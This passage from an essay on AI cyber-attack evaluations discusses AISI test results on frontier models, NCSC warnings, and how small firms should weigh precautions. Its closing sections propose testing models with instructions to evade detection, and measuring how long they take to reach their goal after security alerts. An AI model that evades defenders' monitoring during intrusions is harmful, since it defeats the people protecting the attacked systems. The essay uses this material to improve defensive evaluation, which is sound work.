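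The small firm can't simply copy the bank. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that setting up a security operations centre usually takes a long time and is often expensive. An organisation has to settle legal questions and policies, then send data from its live systems to a new platform before anyone can act on it. AI defenders may not fill the gap soon either. Chismon thinks they could struggle to keep up with AI attackers because defenders, unlike attackers, have to avoid breaking things. The NCSC suggests that organisations automate the least risky actions first. These often consist of advising a human, which is of little help at night to a firm with nobody on duty.

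Hardening may therefore be a better first purchase for the firm. If closing off easy routes halved the attacker's success rate, the firm would save £7,500 a year without anyone having to monitor its systems. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that, in his company's experience, the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, where security tends to be less mature. His impression, though not a measurement, suggests that the small firm's mistake is the more common one.

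### Precaution or credibility

Officials who favour acting early have said so publicly. According to Professional Security, Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, spoke in November of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents and warned leaders that they might one day have to explain why they saw the signs and still chose badly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings on the Astra models "a conservative estimate" and saw no evidence that the acceleration will slow. The heads of the Five Eyes agencies agree that the matter is urgent.

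The opposing view, that inflated warnings waste money and erode trust, has fewer named supporters. TechRadar mentions people online who called the alarm over Mythos Preview a publicity stunt and recalled that OpenAI once held back GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be fairly harmless. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more carefully against treating capability as risk, citing an expected surge in phishing that didn't happen, but they don't oppose early warnings.

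The comparison with GPT-2 is weak because a government institute, AISI, ran its own tests of Mythos and Astra, and its forecasts have so far been too low. It expected no model to solve Zero Energy in 2026, and Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. If AISI habitually exaggerated, its forecasts would have been too high. However, these were forecasts of test results, and AISI could underestimate those and still overstate the harm.

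The worry about trust deserves more attention. National warnings are rather like alerts in a security operations centre, in that people who have had many false ones stop reading them. Horne's prediction can at least be checked against the number of cases in which the NCSC gives support, which was 337 in the year to August 2026. If that number barely changes over the next two years, businesses will have some reason to discount the next warning, even allowing for unreported attacks.

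How much evidence a warning needs depends on what people would have to do in response. Suppose a measure would remove the whole expected loss of the small firm discussed earlier. If the attacker's success rate is 12%, the measure is worth up to about £3,000 a year. If the rate is 60%, it is worth up to £15,000. Whichever rate is right, the firm should buy the measure if it costs less than £3,000 and reject it if it costs more than £15,000. The dispute about missing defenders affects the decision only if the price is between those amounts.

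I think precaution is justified for most of what the NCSC and the ministers asked for, because turning on updates, removing old passwords and testing backups cost little. The sceptics have a stronger case when someone uses the same test result to sell a company an expensive new system. Officials would keep more credibility by saying which recommendations would still make sense if the test had exaggerated the danger fivefold.

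### Better ways to report the results

The easiest remedy is for evaluators to state which organisations a test is meant to represent. For Zero Energy, the statement might read: "a small company with strong configuration, updates at least ten weeks old, no cloud services, an intruder already inside and nobody watching". AISI published most of these facts as caveats, but readers still have to work out from a list of caveats whether the result applies to them. Evaluators could also give a rough estimate of how many organisations fit the description. The estimate would be poor at first, but readers already make their own, and a published one is easier to correct.

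Evaluators could also report alerts beside success rates. Ghanem was already complaining in February 2025 that hacking tests represented monitoring badly. A simple count of alerts has limited use because many may repeat the same warning. It would be more useful to publish how long the model takes to reach its goal after the first serious alert.

Suppose a model succeeds in ten runs. It reaches its goal within an hour of the first serious alert in two runs, in one to six hours in three, and later in five. A team that always contains an intruder within an hour of that alert would have stopped eight of the ten attacks. A team that needs six hours would have stopped five, and a firm that checks its alerts only on Mondays might have stopped none. A bank and a small firm could each use the same table to look up the result for their own response time, and the evaluator wouldn't need to hire any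 analysts.

Such a table is useful only if the test gives the model a reason to avoid detection. Evaluators should run the test again with instructions to avoid detection and a penalty for each serious alert, and publish both sets of results. The attackers in the April experiments set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy, so the difference might be small, but that would also be useful to know. Small evasion tasks like Irregular's are cheaper to run, but they can't measure how long a model would go undetected during a full attack.

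Testing the same model with and without defenders would measure the overstatement directly. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, another twelve runs on Zero Energy would total about $2,000. The responders would cost more because they would have to cover about 185 hours of attacks, but that is little time compared with the five months AISI spent building the range. Twelve runs would also be enough to detect a large effect. If responders cut the model's successes from twelve out of twelve to six, luck alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in seventy.

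The result would still describe only one team, so evaluators could test several teams of different quality, including one busy with false alarms from simulated employees, and report the range of results. To compare models over time, they could use the same AI defender in every test, as long as nobody treats it as a typical security team. They should also count the servers that defenders switch off, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by switching them all off.
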